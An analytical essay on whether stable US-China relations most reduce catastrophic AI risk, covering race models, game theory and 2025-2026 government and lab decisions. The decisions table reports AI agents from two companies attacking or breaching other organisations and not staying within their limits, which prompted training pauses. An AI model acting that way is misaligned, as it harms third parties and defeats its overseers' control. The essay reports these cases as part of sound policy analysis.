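# Great-power stability and catastrophic AI risk: the argument and its critics

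## The claim and the positions against it

Great-power stability is a condition in which rival great powers have little reason to expect or start a war with each other and can manage crises between them. A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. Lists of great powers differ. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, counted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, while Clare (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, left out Britain and France and added India. The most important pair for artificial intelligence is the United States and China.

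Some researchers think that keeping relations between the United States and China stable is the most effective way to lower catastrophic AI risk, meaning the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or worse. Their critics would focus instead on preparing at home, staying ahead of China, or working with the companies that build AI systems.

Much of the argument depends on how governments would behave as AI approaches and passes human ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes military tasks in its definition, which helps explain why defence planners are interested. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. Loss of control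 means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out that a government that thought its rival was close to superintelligence could have two different fears. It might fear that the rival would dominate it economically, technologically and militarily, which would be a reason to hurry or to attack. It might also fear that the system would endanger everybody, including the rival, which would be a reason to talk. Much of the case for stability rests on the hope that calmer relations would give the second fear more weight.

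### The chain of premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

- Hostile relations make governments value speed over safety, raise the chance of war and block cooperation against shared dangers.
- Much of catastrophic AI risk passes through those three routes.
- Governments, and people who influence them, can improve relations or at least keep them from getting worse.
- Therefore stability is the main lever on catastrophic AI risk.

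The premises, if true, support only a weak version of the claim, that great-power stability helps reduce catastrophic AI risk. The conclusion is the strong version, that stability helps more than anything else a country could do with the same money, attention and political capital. Supporting that requires comparing stability with the alternatives. Someone could accept every premise and still reject the strong version, for instance because they think binding domestic safety rules would remove more risk and be easier to get.

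The argument about speed depends on what writers on AI call a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards because each fears losing to one that does. Abraham and colleagues describe how two countries can get stuck there: neither can slow down alone without losing out, though both would gain if they slowed down together. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps questions the assumption that speed is the problem. She argues that the greater danger is a long period before AGI in which each side guesses at what the other has, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable.

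The risk that AI leads to catastrophe through war depends at least as much on what states believe AI can do as on what it can actually do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to that volume, notes that an AI-enabled first strike capable of disarming a nuclear power may be technically unrealistic, but that a state could still attack because it feared its rival was about to become capable of one.

The security dilemma underlies both routes: steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Abraham and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, add that the problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI fits that description well. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in its own power grid's software. Chinese analysts cannot easily tell whether the same model will also be used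 to find flaws in their grid's software, so China builds one too, and American analysts then face the same problem. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue more generally that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical.

Clare quotes the scholars Adam Liff and John Ikenberry on the textbook security dilemma, in which both states are content with the existing order and arm only because each misreads the other. Reassurance works in that case because it corrects a mistake. If one state does want to overturn the order, its rival's suspicion is accurate, and reassurance has much less to correct.

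Some direct evidence from outside AI supports the route through blocked cooperation. *Great power conflict*, a research profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists two cases from 2022. China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan, and the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after Russia invaded Ukraine. In both cases, a territorial dispute damaged talks about a shared danger. The cases were picked to illustrate a point, so they show that this spillover happens but give little evidence of how often.

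### Where the claim came from

The claim rests on the concept of a risk factor, something that raises the chance of several catastrophes without being one itself. The philosopher Toby Ord developed the concept in *The Precipice* (2020), and *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, traces the definition to him. The entry also defines the opposite term, a security factor, which lowers the probability. The concept is modelled on public health, where researchers sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord asked the same sort of question about humanity's survival and named great-power war as a leading candidate for a risk factor. Tse had already compared great-power conflict to tobacco in 2018 and applied the comparison to AI, warning that countries in a race might sacrifice safety research.

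Clare then described three ways the harm could come about. Tension between great powers could make other risks worse, a war could cause a catastrophe directly, or a war could leave humanity weakened when a further disaster arrives. The AI argument relies most on the first pathway, which requires no war, and takes its claims about speed and cooperation from it. Clare was least sure about this pathway. He recognized that tension might also do some good by pushing states to develop defensive technology and by keeping them from all adopting the same bad policy. He estimated probabilities for the pathways that involve war or new weapons, but left tension out of his model because he was too uncertain about it for a model to be useful.

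Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, later shifted the emphasis from war to technology. Its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* treats technology competition between great powers as a "root driver" of catastrophic risk. It examines seven effects, grouped under war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technology. For most of them, more intense competition seems likely to raise the risk, though the report describes the size of the effects, and in some cases their direction, as very uncertain. Its largest concern is whether anyone can do much about the problem, since both states and the people inside them have strong incentives to compete.

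None of these writers quite asserts the strong version. Founders Pledge calls great-power competition "likely one of the biggest drivers of existential risk". 80,000 Hours ranks great-power conflict among the top problems but says that working directly on the risks from AI, bioweapons or nuclear weapons may achieve more.

The current centre of the work is RAND, an American research institute with long experience of nuclear strategy. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed a proposal that great powers should deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. RAND now has a research effort, described in *Stability*, that looks for strategies to prevent great-power conflict over advanced AI and to avoid what it calls "catastrophic instability on the path to AGI". Its researchers ask a narrower question than Ord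 and Clare, who asked about great-power relations in general. They ask mainly how competition over AI could itself start a crisis.

They also tend to treat stability as something that makes other work possible. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want enough stability among competitors for people to build whatever else a world with AGI would need. This gives stability a smaller role than if it were the main way to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

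These sources are not fully independent of one another. Clare did most of the research for his post at Founders Pledge, which is among the donors, or advisers to donors, whose gifts support RAND's work on AGI. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. Still, agreement among several reports from one intellectual circle is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected sources.

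### Peace, friendship and competition

People who argue about "good relations" with China often mean different things. They may mean that the United States and China are not at war, that the two countries have a degree of trust and goodwill, or that neither is trying to outdo the other in AI. At present, only the first is true.

The Cold War shows that the absence of war is too low a standard for stability, because rivalry can produce catastrophic risk even in peacetime. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, yet the number of nuclear warheads worldwide grew from 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, according to 80,000 Hours. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and agents that accidentally escaped from its laboratories killed dozens of people.

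The same period suggests that friendship is too high a bar. RAND's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* notes that Washington and Moscow built guardrails around their nuclear competition while still competing, and recommends something similar with Beijing, starting with sharing information about AI incidents and good safety practice. The presidents' meetings in 2026 are an example of this kind of effort. Stability as defined at the outset falls between the two bars. It requires that neither side expects war and that both can handle a crisis, but they can still dislike each other and compete.

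A stable relationship in that sense should lower the chance of war almost by definition, and it should make limited cooperation easier. It is much less clear that it would slow AI development. Two countries that feel safe from attack can still race for markets and prestige, and their developers can still skip tests. Good relations also do not guarantee that stability will last, since, as Tse observed, a powerful new technology could change the incentives even of countries on good terms. For stability to reduce risk by slowing development, it would therefore have to come with either an agreement about the race itself or enough trust to make losing it seem tolerable.

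### Three kinds of critic

One group puts domestic readiness first, meaning what a country can do by itself to prevent and detect AI harm, and to limit the damage and recover quickly when harm occurs (resilience). The main source for this position is Jackson (2026), *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, because firms and agencies are putting unpredictable systems into networks that were already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. He argues that countries which absorb such accidents well will come out ahead in the long run. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees a greater threat in individuals and small groups who could use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction than in war between great powers. Both arguments count against the premise that much of the risk depends on hostile relations between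 great powers, since software failures and terrorist attacks can happen without them. An early and blunter version appears in a reader's comment on *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights*, which argues that, besides making great-power war less likely, people should limit the harm it would do by making sure that countries outside the fighting could survive the loss of trade, food and fuel.

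Readiness and stability can also work together. Mazarr centres his strategy for stability on resilience, reasoning that a country able to ride out an attack gives its rival little cause to launch one and has less cause to panic. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar argument. The disagreement with the readiness camp is therefore about which should come first when money and attention are short, and it matters far more for the strong version of the claim than for the weak one.

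Critics who put a national lead first dispute both whether relations can improve and which outcomes to fear. NIPP (2026), a publication of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, traces the technology race to opposed preferences about how the world should be organised, with AI as a means to the power to shape it. It also doubts that China would comply with agreements. These arguments challenge the premise that relations can be improved and deny the condition under which reassurance resolves a security dilemma. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), from the American company that makes the Claude models and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI to repress their citizens and shift the balance of power. A world dominated by China could be stable, so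 on this view stability is the wrong thing to maximise. Clare had conceded a version of this point, that a well-meaning power that cut its forces to ease tension might make a worse one more likely to win if war still broke out.

The remaining critics doubt that rivalry between states is what makes AI development unsafe. Some question the idea of a race itself. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership, and Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects that AI has no endpoint comparable to a working bomb or a Moon landing. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* prefers to describe the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. If there is no finish line, there is less reason to skip safety work to reach it first. But leaders who wrongly believe in a finish line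 will act much as if it existed, so this objection also needs evidence about what they believe. Mazarr offers a little, reporting that neither the US nor the Chinese government so far seems to think a decisive moment is near.

Other critics accept that there is a race but place it among companies. Brundage, who thinks the competition is dangerous, already sees corner-cutting in the commercial sector, and RAND's description of its stability work mentions competition between the leading AI laboratories as well as between states. If American laboratories would rush to beat each other anyway, better relations with China would relieve little of that pressure. This objection challenges the premise that hostility between states is what makes developers put speed before safety. It does not weaken the argument about war, because two governments can blunder into a crisis over AI whatever made the companies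 hurry.

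## How rivalry can reduce safety: the race models

The formal argument that rivalry makes AI less safe goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models how much care a developer would take if it feared coming second. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models extend or challenge it. Its competitors are "teams", which could be companies or countries. The model assumes very little about AI itself, only that being first is worth a great deal and that precautions slow a team down.

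### The basic model

Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values of e above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

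There are n teams, each with a random capability between 0 and µ. Cutting corners can raise a team's score by at most 1, so when µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. The lead, ∆, is the capability gap between the top two teams.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − ∆. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − ∆, the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind instead, the leader wins and the laggard expects s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when

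s(1 − e) ≥ s − ∆, which simplifies to s ≤ ∆/e.

The leader can therefore take as much care as ∆/e before the laggard finds it worthwhile to undercut. Safety cannot exceed 1, so

leader's safety = ∆/e, or 1 if ∆/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and the same reason, which is that beyond that point the laggard's gain from winning does not make up for the extra danger. The leader has no reason to change its level of care either. If the laggard chooses s − ∆, more care would lose the leader the race, and less would add risk when it is already winning.

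| Lead (∆) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The second and fourth rows explain why both sides of the debate can use this model. Halving enmity does exactly as much good as doubling the lead. Someone who wants stable relations with China can cite the first effect, and someone who wants the United States further ahead can cite the second. (The political case for a lead also depends on who wins, which the formula ignores.)

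A policy's effects on the lead and on enmity can also cancel out. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader restricts its rival's access to chips. If that raises the lead to 0.3 but the resentment raises enmity to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Concessions that halve both enmity and the lead would also leave safety unchanged. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so the model cannot settle which policy is better. Advocates of either policy need to estimate its effect on both the lead and enmity.

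Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high for two reasons: the states may be bitter rivals, or the technology may shift power so much that losing would be dangerous. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners on safety over a next-generation fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. Diplomacy can ease hostility, but it can do much less about the danger of losing, at least until both governments trust that the winner would not exploit its position.

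Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. With µ and e both equal to 1 and all capabilities public, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The risk rises because the leader's capability advantage over the second team tends to shrink as more teams join, and the leader chooses less safety when its advantage is smaller.

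### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which each team knows nobody's capability, not even its own, with races in which it knows only its own and races in which it knows everyone's. They found the first kind safest and called this "the curse of too much information".

When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader skimps on safety if the runner-up is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can assume that it is probably ahead and take its time. Only weak teams then take the risk of skimping on safety, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. A team that does not know even its own capability cannot tell whether taking the risk would help it.

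With two teams, enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero with no information, 33% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is higher when capabilities are private, at 56%, while the figure for public capabilities is still 42%. Keeping capabilities private is therefore not always safer than making them public, even in the model best known for warning against openness.

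In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding luck. Their variable m measures decisiveness, or how reliably the higher score wins. If two states' scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring state wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 88% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, their results converge on the ∆/e formula.

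They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close lower their safety standards sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous condition once decisiveness (m) passes about 6.

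Their historical illustrations come from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Credible information about the real Soviet arsenal might have prevented much of this buildup. Such information can also speed up a race. Sputnik publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, sped up the American satellite programme.

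These cases make the mechanisms believable, but they were chosen to fit the theory. They also mostly cover how fast states built things, with little on which safety measures anyone dropped.

The results suggest that transparency would calm an AI race, an idea raised by Sarah Kreps among others, only under some conditions. It should help if the two countries are far apart, or if progress is uncertain enough that neither expects a small advantage to decide the outcome. If they are nearly level and both think the finish is near, publishing exact capabilities could increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can also raise the risk, because governments that believe it will treat the race as more decisive than it is.

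### Catching up, and safety research that backfires

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in a working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a larger lead can reduce safety, which never happens in the basic model.

In this model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely both to win the competition and to cause a disaster. A state can deploy without risk once it reaches the top level of knowledge, so the question is whether both states can wait until then.

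Whether a technology gap is dangerous depends on the laggard. If its inferior technology gives it little chance of success, or it does not much mind losing, it waits to deploy. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because it now has something worth deploying. But a laggard that strongly wants to avoid losing and has technology good enough to gamble on will deploy it before understanding it, and the leader may then rush to finish first. In that situation a tie is safer than a gap, because a state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

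This weakens the argument for a lead more than the argument for lower enmity. At high enmity, a lead protects everyone only if it is so large that the laggard gives up. A moderate lead over a capable and frustrated rival may be worse than none. Lower enmity never raised the risk of disaster in the working paper, or in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues themselves suggest that building trust may work better than trying to adjust the gap between rivals.

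Their other main result concerns risk compensation, in which people take more chances with a technology when it becomes safer. If researchers make the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, this directly reduces the risk, but states that had been holding back may now decide that it is safe enough to use.

In the working paper's low-enmity example, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, the states can settle into a cautious pattern in which neither deploys anything while one is behind. Below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. With the paper's other numbers held fixed, cutting the risk per deployment from 21% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Cutting the risk per deployment further lowers the overall chance, because the states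 are already deploying everything and can't become less cautious.

This problem is worse when enmity is low, which complicates the stability argument. Bitter rivals are already deploying their riskiest systems, so making those systems safer reduces the risk. States on better terms show more restraint, which a modest safety improvement can undo. Overall risk still never falls as enmity rises, so this is not a reason to want more enmity. It does mean that good relations and technical safety work are imperfect substitutes, and that sharing small safety advances with a rival could occasionally do harm. The working paper's practical suggestion is to hold some findings back until they make a large difference.

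### Three games

In the models described so far, safety is a matter of degree, but much of the policy debate is about a yes-or-no choice between racing and holding back, and about which game from game theory best describes the two countries' situation.

Abraham and colleagues see the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, where each side would rather hold back if the other does but will race if it expects the other to race. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who will each chase a hare instead if they expect the others to leave. In a third possible game, holding back is best even if the rival races, because winning an unsafe race would also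 be a loss.

Which game applies depends on the payoffs. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1, a world in which both sides hold back at 0.8, a rival's safe victory at 0.5 (so enmity is 0.5), and a disaster at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one state's expected payoffs under three beliefs about the risk of losing control of the AI.

| Belief about the chance of disaster | This state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
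|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** 5% if one side races, 10% if both do | Hold back | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| | Race | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| **Trust dilemma:** 30% if one side races, 45% if both do | Hold back | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| | Race | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| **Restraint is best:** 30% if one side races, 60% if both do | Hold back | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| | Race | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the trust dilemma, it does so only if the rival races, and in the last game it never does.

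Whether a state faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous it thinks racing alone would be. With these values, a state that could race unopposed would still prefer mutual restraint if it put the risk above 20%. If calmer relations raised the value of mutual restraint from 0.8 to 0.9, that threshold would drop to 10%. If the value of mutual restraint fell to 0.6, a state with the beliefs in the first game would prefer a two-sided race (0.68) to an agreement, so there would be no dilemma for diplomats to solve.

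The last game requires a different belief, that joining a race already under way would make it much more dangerous. With a 30% risk from the rival alone, the combined risk would have to exceed 53% before holding back was the better response. A government might well think AI extremely dangerous and still conclude that its own restraint would achieve little if its rival carried on. With enmity at 0.2, the threshold drops to 38%. With enmity at 1, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing to the state, so it would race at any risk short of certain disaster.

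*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same temptation in words, warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing imply that the race would be very dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a race risks war as well as loss of control, so a rational state should want an agreement. For anyone who accepts those premises, this is a good argument against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. But a government can consistently expect a large advantage and think its engineers can control the system, and the prisoner's dilemma still applies to that government.

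In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain as much control as it hopes. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing still never does worse than holding back. Both are worth 3 if the rival holds back, and racing is worth 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Their conclusion follows only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, or if racing makes the rival more likely to race, which they also argue. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

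A trust dilemma is safer than a prisoner's dilemma, but both states racing is still a stable outcome. In the middle game of the table, a state does better by holding back only if it thinks there is at least a 38% chance that its rival will do the same. At enmity 1, the threshold is 73%. Better relations can therefore help both by making a rival's restraint more likely and by reducing how sure of it a state needs to be.

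The speed of detection also affects this calculation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models whether states would keep an agreement, notes that with rapid detection, the first state to break it might have only about an even chance of winning the resulting race. Suppose that this state values winning at twice the value of continued cooperation, and losing at nothing. With an even chance of winning, cheating would at best match cooperation, and any risk of disaster would make it worse. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 80%, cheating would be better than cooperating until the risk of disaster reached 37.5%. Fast detection could therefore support restraint even between governments that dislike each other.

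More recent formal work disagrees about how much the size of the disaster matters. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of catastrophe appears identically in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy, so a worse disaster would not slow the race. The right-hand column of the table gives a similar result if one racer is as dangerous as two. The state then faces the same risk whatever it does, so racing is the better response at any level of danger. If a state's own haste adds to the danger, the cost no longer cancels out.

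*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the loss from an uncontrolled AI can exceed the gain from winning. The three games above counted a disaster as 0. Counting it as −1 would lower the level of risk at which mutual restraint beats racing alone from 20% to 10%, and a worse disaster would lower it further. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that including cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Whether a government acts on this reasoning depends on its own estimate of the danger, so persuading leaders that loss of control is a real possibility may matter as much as improving relations between them.

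### Relaxing the assumptions

All the models built on *Racing to the Precipice* assume that safety work slows developers down. Some of it does, such as delaying a release to run more tests, but other safety work makes a product more useful. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect that being able to check what AI systems have done will become a competitive advantage, because customers will pay for results they can trust. But they also expect firms to deploy unchecked systems when they keep the profit and other people bear the risk. So competition may well encourage precautions that protect customers, but the models' trade-off between safety and speed still applies to precautions that protect everyone else.

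A related argument is that racing helps safety because researchers learn more from studying advanced systems and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers get half as long with each generation of systems before the next arrives. They add that testing for dangerous behaviour has little value if nobody can stop development when a test goes badly. Their answer is convincing on the time available at each level of capability, but nobody knows how much safety research a given amount of time would produce.

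The assumption of a single finish line is harder to defend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a first AGI might be safe and a later one might not, and that if no single step is decisive, dominance might require being many steps ahead. But removing the finish line does not remove the incentive to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed of development, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate regardless of how fast they go. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

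Faster progress on safety, a greater hazard and more patience all favour holding the pace down. The two firms can still get stuck racing, and in one version of the model this can happen even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can. So AI's lack of a finish line, which critics of race language often point out, does not show that competition is harmless.

The winner also may not take everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think large leads will be hard to keep while states can steal each other's models. A smaller prize should lower enmity as the race models define it, which is reassuring. But if the loser survives and deploys its own system, that system could also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the danger too, both states took less care, partly because each gained less from its own precautions while the other remained careless.

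The remaining assumption is that states make the choices. In practice companies build most frontier systems, but the basic model can include them. The leader has to worry about whichever rival is most tempted to overtake, so its safety cannot exceed the lowest value of ∆/e among its rivals. Imagine an American company with a Chinese rival 0.3 behind at enmity 1, and an American rival 0.1 behind at enmity 0.5. The Chinese rival limits the leader's safety to 0.3 and the American rival limits it to 0.2, so the lower, American limit applies. Halving enmity between the countries would raise the Chinese limit to 0.6 but leave the leader's safety capped at 0.2. If the American rival were much less hostile, or further behind, the Chinese company would set the limit and better relations between the countries would raise it.

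A government can change this by imposing the same safety rules on all its companies. In the example, binding rules could raise the American leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.3 without letting the Chinese company overtake it, but going further would require a larger lead or lower enmity. Fear of China can also keep the government from raising safety as far as the existing lead allows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

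## What governments and laboratories have done under competitive pressure

The race models predict that developers and governments will take less care than they would without a rival. An example would be a decision to relax a precaution because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Of the eight decisions from 2025 and 2026 listed in the table, four seem to support this prediction and four seem to count against it.

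| Decision | Reason given | Rival named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | The other system would already have raised the risk | Other developers |
| US government, July 2025: AI Action Plan to remove rules that slow AI | American dominance in AI | "Global competitors", chiefly China |
| US government, December 2025: permits sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China | Better that China use American chips than build its own | China |
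| Anthropic, February 2026: drops its unconditional promise to pause | Pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace | Other developers |
| OpenAI, August 2026: pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents had attacked another company | None |
| Anthropic, August 2026: suspends some evaluations and training environments | Better security, after its models breached three organisations | None |
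| President Trump, September 2026: rejects new limits | The United States leads and must go on leading | China |
| OpenAI, September 2026: pauses more training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Agents did not reliably stay within their limits | None |

The US government cited competition with China, while the two companies, in rules about their own conduct, cited competition with any other developer.

### Decisions in Washington

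The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), also titled "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The statement refers only to "global competitors", but Ford's same-day summary for Lawfare, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), described the plan as a policy for a race with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI rules and buying more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department. The plan also recommended research into interpreting and controlling AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

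Other officials stated the trade-off more bluntly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a country which paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered AI into a range of military systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its operators intend.) Hegseth came closer than anyone else in these cases to openly choosing speed over safety because of foreign competition. But he was talking about military use, so his words are weak evidence about how carefully companies train new models.

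In September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for an AI slowdown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. In the race models, a lead lets the front-runner take more care, but Trump treated the American lead as a reason to keep up the pace.

It is harder to tell whether fear of China caused these choices. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed the president had been right. But R1 is unlikely to have prompted the decision, because Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the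 order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

The Biden administration also feared China. Axios reporters quoted by Transformer wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Biden still imposed the reporting rules. In his farewell address, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he warned that without safeguards, AI could create new threats, but he also insisted that America, not China, must lead. Two successive administrations faced the same rival and made opposite choices about safety rules, which suggests that domestic politics had at least as much to do with the change as relations with China did.

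The US government lost some of its capacity for AI safety work for reasons unrelated to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump created to shrink the federal government, targeted all probationary employees for dismissal. These employees included most of the federal staff working on AI, some of whom worked on AI safety.

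Rivalry can still affect policy by giving opponents of regulation an argument that persuades both parties. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both talked about beating China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

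The argument that regulation would help China does not always decide the outcome, even when the side using it wins. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

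### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they need. Since April 2025, it has said that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, because that system would already have raised the risk and OpenAI's precautions would prevent less harm.

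To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the other release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition would stop two companies from cutting their safeguards in response to each other until none were left, provided that both followed it and judged the other's safeguards correctly. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered any of them.

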